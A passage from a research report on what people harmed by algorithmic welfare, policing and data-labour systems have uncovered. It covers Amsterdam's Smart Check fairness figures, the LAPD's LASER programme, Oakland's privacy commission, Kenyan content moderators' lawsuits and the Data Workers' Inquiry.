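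The government may later have made the opposite mistake. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people compensated were not victims, according to insiders who spoke to the newspaper NRC. These parents qualified because the authority had supposedly stopped their allowance without sending a letter. The insiders said officials had records showing that many of the letters had been sent, but politicians blocked their use for fear of seeming to mistreat parents again. The ministry replied that nobody could give a reliable number without reassessing every file, and that it had decided to believe parents who said they had received no letter. Totals for the scandal's victims are therefore uncertain. The episode also shows why harmed people's accounts should be checked against records, even when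 the authorities have wronged many of them.

Welfare recipients in Rotterdam knew less about their city's algorithm. The city calculated a fraud-risk score for each of them, using information that ranged from the length of their last romantic relationship to whether they played sports, according to Global Voices' *Undertones*. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, found that few of the people flagged realised a machine had scored them. In 2023 journalists who had obtained the code, along with training data that the city released by accident, showed that the system rated women, parents and people with limited Dutch as riskier. Rotterdam admitted in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that it had never run code to check whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

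From 2016, under the Robodebt scheme, Australia's government compared the income that benefit recipients had declared each fortnight with their annual income from tax records, divided equally over the year. This didn't require machine learning. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging spread her wages over all 26 fortnights. She therefore appeared to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she had truthfully declared nothing, and the government demanded repayment.

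Recipients soon worked out what was wrong with the scheme, and by early 2017 volunteers were collecting their accounts on a website called Not My Debt. Ministers defended the scheme, and the responsible department kept using the method after losing cases at a tribunal. In November 2019 the Federal Court declared a debt calculated this way unlawful. In 2023 a royal commission reported that government lawyers had warned against the method before the scheme began.

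Of these three cases, Robodebt best supports the idea that harmed people can find faults in a system. Claimants identified the error by comparing the government's figures with their own payslips, although the government's lawyers already knew about it. The Dutch parents could describe how the tax authority had treated them, but finding the discrimination in its software required access to the software.

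### The council's advice and the city's response

In 2019 Amsterdam began work on Smart Check ("Slimme Check" in Dutch), an algorithm for screening welfare applications. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes its history. Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and pass the doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check would not reject anyone by itself, but officials hoped it would take over the first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases.

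The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate contributions from the facts it considers, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score. The final version used 15 facts, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations, and it sent any application that scored above 0.56 for further investigation.

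The model learned from past investigations, so if caseworkers had wrongly suspected some groups more than others, the model could do the same. The city knew of this risk and planned to test for it.

The city also consulted its Participation Council, a standing body that advised on welfare. The ordinance that established it, the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), allowed up to 15 members. It reserved at least a third of the seats for clients of the welfare and sheltered-work services, and most of the rest for organisations representing clients, including trade unions. The city had to weigh the council's advice but could reject it. In this report's terms, the members were affected people and advocates. Some may have been wrongly investigated, but membership did not require it.

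Many of them had long experience of the welfare system. Anke van der Vliet, now in her 70s, helped found a group called Women on Welfare in the late 1970s. Members like her resembled the Cumbrian farmers in their long experience.

The project team explained to the council in late 2021 what Smart Check was for, what data it used and how the team had analysed it for bias. Two more meetings followed. "We distrusted it from the start," van der Vliet told the journalists, adding that everyone was against it. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, for reasons set out on the city's research website, Openresearch.amsterdam:

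- Variables such as year of birth built bias into the model, and treating age as a risk factor for fraud was discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to catch a small percentage of irregular applications was disproportionate. The council's letter put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3 per cent.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

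The city accepted the parts of this advice that it could turn into changes to the model. It used fewer variables, removed age and others that might lead to discrimination, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. But it refused to stop, and by then the council had ended its involvement.

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. Paul de Koning, a consultant who later managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported it, because its members felt too strongly about the benefit system and feared another scandal.

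### How the model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants

In May 2022, two months after the council's letter, the city's analysts tested the first version of the model. They ran it on recent applications, and investigators rechecked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The analysts found that it wrongly flagged migrants and men more often than other people.

How large the bias was depends on how one counts. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the city's original model:

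| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

In an example with 1,000 applicants from each group, the model flags 530 non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly, and 346 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly. The false positive share, meaning the share of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged, is about 18 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 14 per cent for Dutch ones. A non-Dutch applicant is therefore about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged.

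The false positive rate is the share of applicants flagged among those whose applications did not need investigating. Lighthouse's percentages imply that this group included 403 of the 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 530 of the 1,000 Dutch applicants. The model flagged 177 of the 403 (44 per cent) and 137 of the 530 (26 per cent). The gap is 18 percentage points, compared with four when wrongly flagged applicants are counted as a share of all applicants.

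(These figures do not give the odds facing an ordinary applicant. About half of the people in them needed investigating, whereas Amsterdam's caseworkers normally flagged only around 7 per cent.)

An applicant who knows her application is correct would probably care most about the false positive rate, which is her own chance of being wrongly flagged. The city decided to equalise the false positive share instead, so that each group would bear the same burden of wrongful investigations. This was a reasonable aim, but it does not protect blameless people equally. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch share to the Dutch level, so that the model wrongly flagged 137 people in each group of 1,000, it would still have flagged 34 per cent of blameless non-Dutch applicants, compared with 26 per cent of blameless Dutch ones.

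The false discovery rate was instead higher for Dutch people, meaning that the model was wrong more often when it flagged them. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, reducing one of these gaps tends to widen another. Choosing which gap matters most is a value judgment. Officials made that choice for Smart Check, although the surveys by Dong and colleagues suggest that people who do not claim benefits are poor judges of what claimants would prefer.

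To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had needed investigating and more to those whose applications had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the link the model had learned between non-Western nationality and a suspicious application. The model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, but after the reweighting this difference almost disappeared.

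The city did not try to correct other biases. The model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, and the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew. A spokesperson later said that the city's bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The results reversed the pattern of the first test. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

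Nobody has fully explained the reversal. The model flagged too many people, probably because its cut-off score suited training data in which more than half of the cases needed investigating. A higher cut-off would have fixed that, but the low cut-off does not explain why the errors shifted from one group to another. Chance may have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 100 people, drawn from equal numbers of men and women, 55 women and 45 men would be enough for a 22 per cent gap. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The pilot may have produced more errors than that, which would make chance a less likely explanation, but the city called its analysis of bias inconclusive.

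Lighthouse Reports and the city also disagree about whether Smart Check was better than the old method. On Openresearch.amsterdam, the city reported that the model appeared to perform better and that false positives fell. Lighthouse found that the pilot mostly increased investigations, while the chance of finding an application that deserved one barely changed. Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI* described the model as no more effective than the caseworkers it was meant to replace.

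The pilot's design makes it hard to tell whether Smart Check did better or worse than caseworkers. According to Lighthouse's methodology, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The joint investigation, however, describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model. If the methodology is right, Smart Check can only be compared with the caseworkers' earlier work on other applications.

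Even the dates differ. Openresearch.amsterdam places the pilot in April to August 2023, and Lighthouse in June to August. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry on Smart Check, gives April to July but lists September as the end date. (The entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at judging applications.)

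Sources also disagree about when the project ended. The city and the joint investigation date the decision to November 2023, but *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives autumn 2024. The chronology on Openresearch.amsterdam has the final evaluation reaching a city council committee in "February of 2023", before the pilot had started. This is probably a slip for February 2024, since the same chronology dates the evaluation to the end of 2023. In all the accounts, the Participation Council gave its advice before the pilot, and the cancellation came after the pilot.

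Hans de Zwart, a researcher and former head of the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom, gave the city similar advice in early November 2023. He argued that the algorithm would always risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced that he was stopping the project. Members of the project team had wanted more time, perhaps another 12 months, to test and refine the model.

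### How good was the council's prediction?

The council was right that discrimination would be a serious problem. The city's own test found bias two months after the council's letter, and after the pilot the project team could not confidently rule out that the model discriminated. The council's foresight was impressive for a lay body that disagreed with a major consulting firm and two data protection reviewers.

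The council's more specific objections are harder to assess. It had singled out year of birth, but the city removed age from the model, so nobody found out how much harm including it would have done. In its published reasons, the council did not predict that the first version would be biased against migrants and men, or that the bias would later turn against Dutch applicants and women. De Zwart does not seem to have predicted the reversal either, though he had warned that reweighting could leave people with some combinations of characteristics, such as migrant women, unprotected.

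The complaint about democratic control was well founded. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the elected city council, learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. She felt that they were informing councillors rather than asking them. Whether the project was disproportionate is partly a moral judgement, but it also depends on how useful the model was. Lighthouse's findings on the model's usefulness support the advisory council, but the city's evaluation does not.

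The 20 months between the council's advice and de Zwart's are weak evidence that claimants notice problems sooner than experts, because the gap depends largely on when the city showed them the project and when they delivered their advice. De Zwart had been advising the city informally on its AI systems for nearly two years when he saw the plan for Smart Check in February 2023. He told the journalists that he nearly fell out of his chair, but his formal recommendation came nine months later. The council's letter warned of bias only two months before the city's own test found it, and the test also showed which groups the model treated worse.

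A single correct prediction is also weak evidence of the council's skill, because the council might have opposed any such system. If de Koning was right that it would never have approved Smart Check, it would have opposed a good model as firmly as a bad one. To judge its skill, we would need to know how it had advised on other projects, including some that turned out well. Still, a general distrust of fraud algorithms was a sensible starting point in the Netherlands in 2022, given what had happened to the parents and in Rotterdam.

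The experts already knew about the risk of bias that the council raised. The city had made avoiding bias an aim of the project, and Sennay Ghebreab, an AI researcher at the University of Amsterdam whose laboratory the city consulted, pointed out the danger of training a model on past investigations. The council differed from the project team mainly in how much weight it gave to that risk. The team thought testing and reweighting could fix bias, while the council thought the possibility of bias was a reason not to proceed, especially when so few applications were fraudulent. In the terms used earlier, the council's contribution was closer to risk prioritisation than to risk identification.

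### What the council could not decide

On Openresearch.amsterdam, the city credits citizen participation with a "crucial role" in developing Smart Check. This is fair for the choice of variables, but there is less evidence that the Participation Council helped to end the project. When Groot Wassink cancelled it, he had the pilot results and de Zwart's recommendation. He later said he would have found an algorithm with enormous bias very difficult to justify, and that other parties "would have rightly criticized me". Elected councillors could hold him to account in a way that the Participation Council could not.

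If the city had followed the council's advice in March 2022, it would have spared the people the model wrongly flagged in the pilot and saved some of the roughly €535,000 it estimates the project cost. But stopping would not have ended discrimination. When the city compared the first version of Smart Check with its caseworkers, it found that the caseworkers were biased too, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch applicants. The city went back to the old process when the project ended. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that going back to a biased process was also a decision. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

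Van der Vliet agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this. She and other advocates would have preferred the city to work on different problems: benefits that did not keep up with the cost of living, the need to document every change in a claimant's circumstances, and the distrust claimants felt from officials. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The city had already decided to look for incorrect applications before it consulted the council in 2021. Members could comment on how it did this but had no say in whether the money should go to other work instead.

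Kersing argued in *The Digital Welfare State* (2026) that data-driven welfare cannot be just unless citizens' lived experience is a structural part of designing, implementing and evaluating it. Amsterdam involved the Participation Council in the design, but the council withdrew when the city would not stop the project, and it had no comparable role in the pilot. Had it stayed, claimants might have helped decide which measure of fairness to use, or noticed that nobody was checking how the model treated parents.

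On 12 December 2023, a few weeks after Groot Wassink announced the end of Smart Check, the city's executive proposed abolishing the Participation Council, and the elected council agreed in January. The Participation Council, which had advised against Smart Check two years earlier, therefore no longer existed when the elected council endorsed the end of the project on 17 April. The explanatory note to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) cites an evaluation that found the participation system was not working properly. The note does not mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence that the Participation Council's opposition led to its abolition.

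A year later the city created a replacement through the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). City staff give the new council more help, including with writing its advice, but the city still only has to consider that advice. An amendment that October opened membership to former claimants and people with relevant expertise. A rule meant to give other people a turn bars former members of the Participation Council, including van der Vliet and the colleagues who examined Smart Check with her.

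## What have communities under predictive policing brought to light, and through which bodies?

Amsterdam's officials explained Smart Check to the Participation Council before they ran it on any applications. Los Angeles police began listing residents as "chronic offenders" in 2011, and campaigners had to sue in 2018 to see the instructions for doing it.

Predictive policing uses past records to forecast crime. Place-based systems forecast where it will happen. PredPol, which academics at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed with the city's police, analysed the type, place and time of crimes recorded over ten years. It then marked squares on a map, each about 150 metres wide, for officers to visit in the next 12 hours. Person-based systems forecast who will commit a crime or be the victim of one, usually by giving people a score. Either kind can create a feedback loop, in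 which police find more crime where they look for it, record it, and treat the record as a reason to look there again.

In a hypothetical example, two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, and each patrol records ten offences a month wherever it works. Six of the city's ten patrols work in the north, so the records show 60 offences there and 40 in the south. Software that assigns patrols in proportion to recorded crime will send six north again, and the next month's 60 and 40 will seem to confirm the forecast. If the software instead sends eight patrols to the district with more recorded crime, the records will show 80 offences in the north and 20 in the south, although the amount of dealing has not changed.

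The example depends on police discovering the offences themselves. Victims report most car thefts, so those records depend much less on where officers patrol. Los Angeles police used PredPol only for thefts of and from vehicles, which probably made its feedback loop weaker than the one in the example, but their person-based programme had a more direct loop.

### Los Angeles: the coalition and the inspector general

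That programme was part of Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration). Its designers compared it to laser surgery, with violent offenders as the tumours. Analysts picked people to score from arrest reports and field interview cards, which officers fill in when they stop someone. In the original version, a person got five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on their record. Every "quality police contact" in the past two years added one point. The 12 highest scorers in each police area went on its list, and commanders assigned officers to send them letters, check for warrants or visit their homes.

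The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group in the poor downtown district of Skid Row, did most to expose how this worked. Before going public, its founders spent six to eight months listening to homeless people, day labourers, young people who had been locked up and undocumented immigrants, according to Just Tech's *Police Surveillance in Los Angeles*. In May 2018 the coalition published *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, which drew on focus groups, a survey of 300 residents and police records obtained through its lawsuit. The Intercept (2018) reported that 76 per cent of those surveyed said police never stopped them, while 2 per cent reported at least 11 stops a week. That 2 per cent is only six people, too few to show how common such treatment was.

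The records were more useful, because they showed how one stop could lead to more, which the coalition described as a "racist feedback loop". Jamie Garcia, a coalition volunteer, explained in CBS News' *LAPD not giving up on data-driven policing, even after scrapping controversial program* that each interview card added a point to a person's score, and that officers sought out people with high scores and stopped them again. Dennis Kato, a deputy chief, confirmed to The Intercept that people left the list only if police did not stop them, and conceded that this was not an ideal system.

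The coalition took its complaints to the Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the department, at a special meeting in July 2018. Three weeks later the commission ordered a review. The commission's staff had access to the department's databases and visited eight of the 21 police areas. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General (2019), in *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies*, confirmed several of the coalition's concerns and added details that outsiders could not have collected.

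| | Coalition's report and records, May 2018 | Inspector general, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing people | Analysts judged subjectively whose records were relevant enough to score | Five of the eight areas took informal referrals from officers, and two did not use the points system |
| Leaving the list | People had to avoid being stopped while officers were looking for them | The department had few rules for removing people, and no dates showing how long they had been listed |
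| Race | The extra policing fell on communities that police had long targeted | 84% of active "chronic offenders" were Latino or black, compared with 83% of people arrested for violent crime |

The review also found that 112 of the 637 people in the database had zero points, apparently because some areas added people without scoring them. Of the 255 people with detailed scores, 44 per cent had at most one arrest for a violent crime. LASER also sent patrols to zones with a history of gun crime. Empty parked police cars accounted for 51 per cent of the time the department counted as police presence there, and three of the zones contained police buildings.

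The inspector general also found signs that the programme affected fewer people than the coalition feared. Officers who tried to check on listed people failed to find them about 70 per cent of the time. Most people with detailed scores had fewer than five points from police contacts, which was less than they would get for a single violent arrest. Stops therefore probably did not put most of them on the list, though they may have mattered a great deal for the few people with 20 or more points from contacts. Police staff said that only contacts involving a gun counted as "quality", which is narrower than Garcia's description, but none of their documents defined the term. For about half of the activity in the database, nobody could tell whether LASER had prompted it.

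The comparison with arrests does not settle the argument about race either, because arrests are also police records. If officers arrest black suspects more readily than white ones, a list can match the arrest figures and still reproduce that bias.

The coalition's figures also need checking. In *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, it wrote that a fifth of the people labelled chronic offenders had no earlier arrests or police contact, and that nearly half were black. In the official figures, 18 per cent had zero points, and 31 per cent of active cases were black. If the coalition's "fifth" comes from the same database, the coalition mistook a missing score for a clean record.

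The police had some evidence that prediction worked. In a trial in three areas of Los Angeles, crime was almost twice as likely to occur in the places PredPol chose as in those crime analysts chose. Patrols following the software reduced expected crime by 7.4 per cent, twice as much as patrols following the analysts. A second study of the trial found no significant difference between the two kinds of patrol in the proportion of minorities among those arrested. This suggests that the software was no more biased than the analysts, but it does not show that either was fair.

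The case for LASER was weaker. Homicides in Newton, the first area to use it, fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, but the department's research partner, which was evaluating the programme, had also helped design it. The inspector general found that from 2017 to 2018 violent crime fell by 5 per cent inside the LASER zones and 4 per cent outside them.

The Los Angeles Police Department ended LASER in April 2019, a day after commissioners questioned its effectiveness. A department spokesman called the data inconsistent, and one commissioner, Shane Murphy Goldsmith, thanked the community members who had long raised concerns. According to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019), the department had already stopped issuing the lists in August 2018, amid an outcry, but the public did not find out until March 2019.

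The coalition wanted abolition. In ending LASER, the department went further than the inspector general, who had recommended written rules, a right of appeal and better data for any future programme of this kind. PredPol lasted another year. The police chief, Michel Moore, dropped it in April 2020, and BuzzFeed News reported from his memo that the reason was the pandemic's effect on the city's budget, not activists' concerns. The coalition can claim much of the credit for ending LASER, but its part in ending PredPol is harder to establish.

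A letter in *Inviting Civil Society Into the AI Conversation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how advocates in Pasco County, Florida, persuaded the US Department of Justice to end federal funding for a local predictive policing programme, but got no reparations for the people it had targeted.

### Oakland: an ordinance and a commission

Surveillance-oversight ordinances are meant to ensure such questions are raised before the police buy anything. Oakland's grew out of protests in 2013 against a plan to connect more than 700 cameras, licence plate readers and gunshot sensors across the city. The elected council limited the plan to the port and airport, and later created a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission of nine volunteers, who drafted the ordinance with city staff. The ACLU of Northern California's *Oakland Becomes Latest Municipality to Reclaim Local Control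 Over Surveillance Technologies* lists Davis, Berkeley and Santa Clara County as having already adopted similar laws.

Under the ordinance, a city department that wants a new surveillance technology must submit a policy for using it. The commission weighs the benefits and harms and makes a recommendation, and the council decides. Each year the department must report how it used the technology and what resulted, and the commission may recommend changing or ending that use. Anyone can sue the city for breaking these rules.

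At the commission's second meeting, in 2016, a deputy police chief publicly explained for the first time how, since 2006, officers had used devices that imitate mobile phone masts to locate people. The commission wrote a policy requiring warrants, and the council adopted it. The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) also credits the commission with uncovering a little-known agreement with the federal immigration agency, which the council then terminated.

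In January 2021 Oakland's council voted unanimously to ban predictive policing, as the commission had unanimously proposed. KTVU's *Oakland 1st to ban predictive policing, biometric surveillance tech* reports that commissioners worked out the ban with police and city lawyers, who disagreed with them on some points. The ban was easier to win because Oakland had already cancelled its purchase of PredPol by early 2017, before the ordinance existed. The city did so after Oakland Privacy, a citizens' group, urged the council to take the software out of the budget.

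The commission has had less success with technology that police already rely on. Licence plate readers do not predict crime, but they record where drivers go and can wrongly flag a car as stolen. In February 2021 the commission recommended suspending them for two years because the police had not produced the required audits. A council committee told the police to hand over the documents instead. It turned out that nobody had carried out audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018, and that the department was keeping data for two years when its own policy allowed six months. Brian Hofer, the commission's chair, sued the city. He told The Oaklandside that he did not think the oversight model could work at all without an inspector general, which Los Angeles had.

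Police say the plate readers help solve serious crimes. Oakland's department credited them with finding missing people and with the arrest of two homicide suspects. In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a contract with Flock Safety, which supplies about 300 plate-reading cameras in the city, but the council approved it 7–1 in December. By late August 2026 officials still had not signed it and nobody had explained why, although the cameras kept running. They recorded about 638 million number plates in 2025, according to Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026).

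The reporting rules still make facts public. In July 2026 police told the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2026) that they had cut off a regional intelligence centre's access to the Flock data. The centre had made 374 searches in about a year, 226 of them related to the federal firearms agency. An internal police audit found the problem, not the commissioners, but their meeting put it on the public record. A month earlier the commissioners had voted 5–0 to recommend the police's revised policy on plate readers.

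Other cities have had similar trouble. In January 2026, members of Berkeley's advisory Police Accountability Board resigned, complaining of delayed information and reversals of agreed policies. Sturm (2026) reported in *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's 'Performative'* that San Francisco tightened its rules on Flock data in October after existing laws failed to prevent questionable searches. The Los Angeles coalition had predicted that this approach would achieve little. According to emails it obtained, Hofer told Los Angeles police in a private presentation that his model had never led to a surveillance proposal being permanently rejected. That may have reassured the police, but it leaves out proposals that departments changed, or never made because they would have had to defend them in public.

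### The West Midlands: experts inside the system

Police in the West Midlands, the English region around Birmingham, get advice much earlier. Since 2019 an ethics committee has reviewed data projects for the chief constable and the elected police and crime commissioner, often while the force's data laboratory was still building them. The commissioner's office publishes the committee's papers and advice.

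Expert reviewers can examine a model's errors before officers act on them, whereas people harmed by a model can report those errors only afterward. In July 2020 the laboratory told the committee it had abandoned a flawed project, and members commended its willingness to stop, according to minutes published by the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2020). At the same meeting, the laboratory presented plans to forecast knife crime.

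The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* gives the fullest list of what the force did with the panel's advice. After members raised concerns about a chatbot for non-emergency calls, the force made it tell callers they were not talking to a person and added a way to reach one. Members also suggested limiting software that searches video footage to serious crimes, and according to the report, their concerns contributed to the policy on its use. They were more doubtful about a model that estimates whether a known stalker will commit a serious crime, or whether a stalking victim will suffer one. They warned that it might produce many false positives and false negatives, and asked to see it again after further development.

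These corrections are useful, but the annual report describes no project that the force abandoned on the panel's advice. By December 2025, West Midlands Police listed four predictive models in use, including the stalking model. The others forecast knife injuries among young people by square kilometre, vehicle thefts by area, and seasonal changes in 26 types of crime. The police case for the stalking model is strong if it works, since someone could die if police miss a dangerous stalker. Knife injuries and stolen cars also tend to reach police records without a patrol finding them, which limits the feedback loop.

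Records of police stops would be riskier to train a model on, because the model could carry racial disparities in those stops into its predictions. Rhodes (2026), in *Black and mixed ethnicity people face higher stop and search rates*, reported that the force was 3.5 times as likely to stop and search black and mixed-ethnicity people as white people.

The question of whether the police should predict crime at all came to the committee mostly from outside. In December 2024 a member mentioned that Amnesty International had written to the force calling for a ban. The same minutes, from the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2025), record plans to bring more projects before the committee and give its advice a formal place in decision-making. Earlier that year the chair had asked whether a senior police officer would attend future meetings. Many admire the committee, including a House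 of Lords committee, but the Home Office responded coolly to a proposal for a national version.

### Who had a seat

Published accounts of the Oakland and West Midlands bodies identify no member whom police had targeted because of a prediction. Most Oakland commissioners in 2021 had day jobs in privacy or technology. One was a manager at Facebook, and another had been San Francisco's chief technology officer. The West Midlands members came from universities, industry, public bodies, charities and policing, according to *Ethical review to support responsible artificial intelligence (AI)*, an academic evaluation based partly on 26 interviews. In 2024–25 two senior officials from the West Midlands commissioner's office joined the panel's work. That year's annual report recommended more community participation.

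Hofer came closest. In 2019 two sheriff's deputies drew their guns on him and his brother after a plate reader wrongly identified their rental car as stolen. He was a harmed person in this report's sense, but the plate reader's error was not a prediction, and by then he had already learned about surveillance as a campaigner and served on the commission for about three years.

The Los Angeles coalition had much closer ties to heavily policed residents, and dozens of community members researched and wrote its later report, *Automating Banishment*. It is unknown how many of them had been on a LASER list, and some people on the lists may never have found out. Only four of the eight areas the inspector general visited routinely sent letters to the people they had listed. The department had the names of all 637 people in its database, so the commission could have contacted them and asked what had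 happened.

Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, told CBS News that the real lesson of the Los Angeles audit was to involve people affected by the technology before choosing the next one. The coalition might well have refused to take part, because it regards advisory boards as a way for police to win support. It had also criticised Ferguson for suggesting to the department that it turn predictive policing into a tool for police accountability.

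## What have content moderators and data workers found by investigating their own work?

Welfare claimants and people on police lists usually encounter an algorithm after officials have started using it, whereas data workers help to make AI systems. They label the examples a model learns from, rate its answers or moderate content, often for an outsourcing firm that a technology company has hired. The work harms many of them, through what they have to read and watch and how their employers treat them. They also see instructions, raw data and mistakes that few people outside the supply chain see.

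Content moderators count as data workers because their decisions become training data. A moderator who removes a death threat from Facebook also labels it as a threat. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues explain in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* that detection models learn from such labels. Other data workers stand in for the AI, including two in France who made a comic about working as human chatbots for Scale AI, a data-labelling company.

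### Labelling toxic text for OpenAI

Language models learn from internet text, some of which is abusive, and early models readily repeated the abuse. OpenAI wanted a filter to prevent this. To make such a filter, people read thousands of passages and mark those that contain violence, hate speech or sexual abuse. A second model learns from the marked passages to recognise similar ones, and the developer uses it to screen training text and the chatbot's replies.

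In late 2021 OpenAI hired Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with a large office in Nairobi, to do the reading and marking. TIME reported in January 2023 that the Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour, and that some of the passages described child abuse, murder and torture in detail. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) summarises the investigation as showing that the workers had no professional safeguard. Sama said it had offered counselling, which workers told TIME was rare and unhelpful. Sama ended the contract in February 2022, months early.

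The case is directly relevant to frontier AI safety because the labels were used in a safety filter for ChatGPT. But it became known mainly for the workers' pay and distress, and it is much less clear whether these conditions made the filter worse.

### Unions and lawsuits

The main lawsuits against Sama came from people who moderated Facebook there for Meta. Daniel Motaung, a South African, sued both companies in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, union busting and inadequate mental health support. A month later, the companies' lawyers asked for a gag order to stop him talking to the press, as Nothias recounts in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. Moderators still at Sama asked the court to lift the secrecy agreements that kept them from testifying, according to The Standard's *Moderators seek court protection to testify against social media firm*.

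In January 2023 Sama announced that it would close its moderation centre, and more than 180 moderators lost their jobs. In March a group of them sued, alleging that the closure was punishment for organising and that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. In May more than 150 people who had worked on content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union, which Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* calls Africa's first for content moderators.

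Meta and Sama have defended their employment practices. Meta also argued that Kenyan courts could not hear the cases because it was not registered in Kenya and did not employ the moderators itself. Judges rejected this argument in 2023, as did the Court of Appeal in September 2024. Between those rulings, a judge ordered Meta to provide psychiatric care, mediation failed, and the court declined to hold the company in contempt.

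The cases were still at an early stage in 2026. In February the court postponed rulings the moderators were waiting for. On 22 April it ordered a Meta director, and several people who had made statements on Sama's behalf, to appear for cross-examination. The combined cases then involved 187 former moderators and had no hearing date, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026) reported that in November The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was still calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. In the United States, Facebook had already agreed in 2020 to pay moderators $52 million to settle a class action over similar content (Africanews, 2023).

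The Kenyan moderators have established that they can sue Meta in Kenya, but their allegations have not yet gone to trial. Politics may also affect their chances. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech*, an investigation by Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026), reports that Sama raised its concerns about the lawsuits with Kenya's president.

### How the Data Workers' Inquiry works

The Data Workers' Inquiry pays workers to investigate their own work and choose the questions themselves, whereas in lawsuits workers can describe what happened to them but lawyers decide which facts matter. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist and computer scientist, conceived the project after years of studying data workers in countries such as Argentina and Bulgaria. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli wrote that she had built a career on their stories while their working conditions stayed the same. She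 began planning the project in mid-2023 with Adio Dinika, then a doctoral student, and later brought in Krystal Kauffman, a data worker and organiser. Its funders were the German research ministry and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded.

Recruitment began with workers Miceli already knew and spread by word of mouth. Candidates had to be data workers who were involved in some way in organising their colleagues. Twenty-five people from ten countries, including Kenya, Syria, Venezuela and Germany, joined as "community researchers" between 2023 and 2025.

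Each worker agreed to work 50 to 70 hours over two to three months at €35 an hour, the rate for an entry-level academic researcher in Germany. The total was €1,750 to €2,450. Some Kenyan moderators told the Associated Press that they had earned $414 a month, and at that wage the total was at least four months' pay. An unpaid project would have favoured workers who could afford to work for free.

The work had four stages:

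1. **Joining.** The organisers interviewed candidates, explained the risks and went through the contract with them in a language they knew.
2. **Investigating.** Workers took training in research methods and chose their own question. Each had an adviser from the organising team and a budget to pay interviewees, illustrators or translators. They then interviewed or surveyed their colleagues.
3. **Preparing the result.** Workers analysed what they had collected and chose a format. Local lawyers checked every piece before publication, and the organisers disguised voices, faces and names where necessary.
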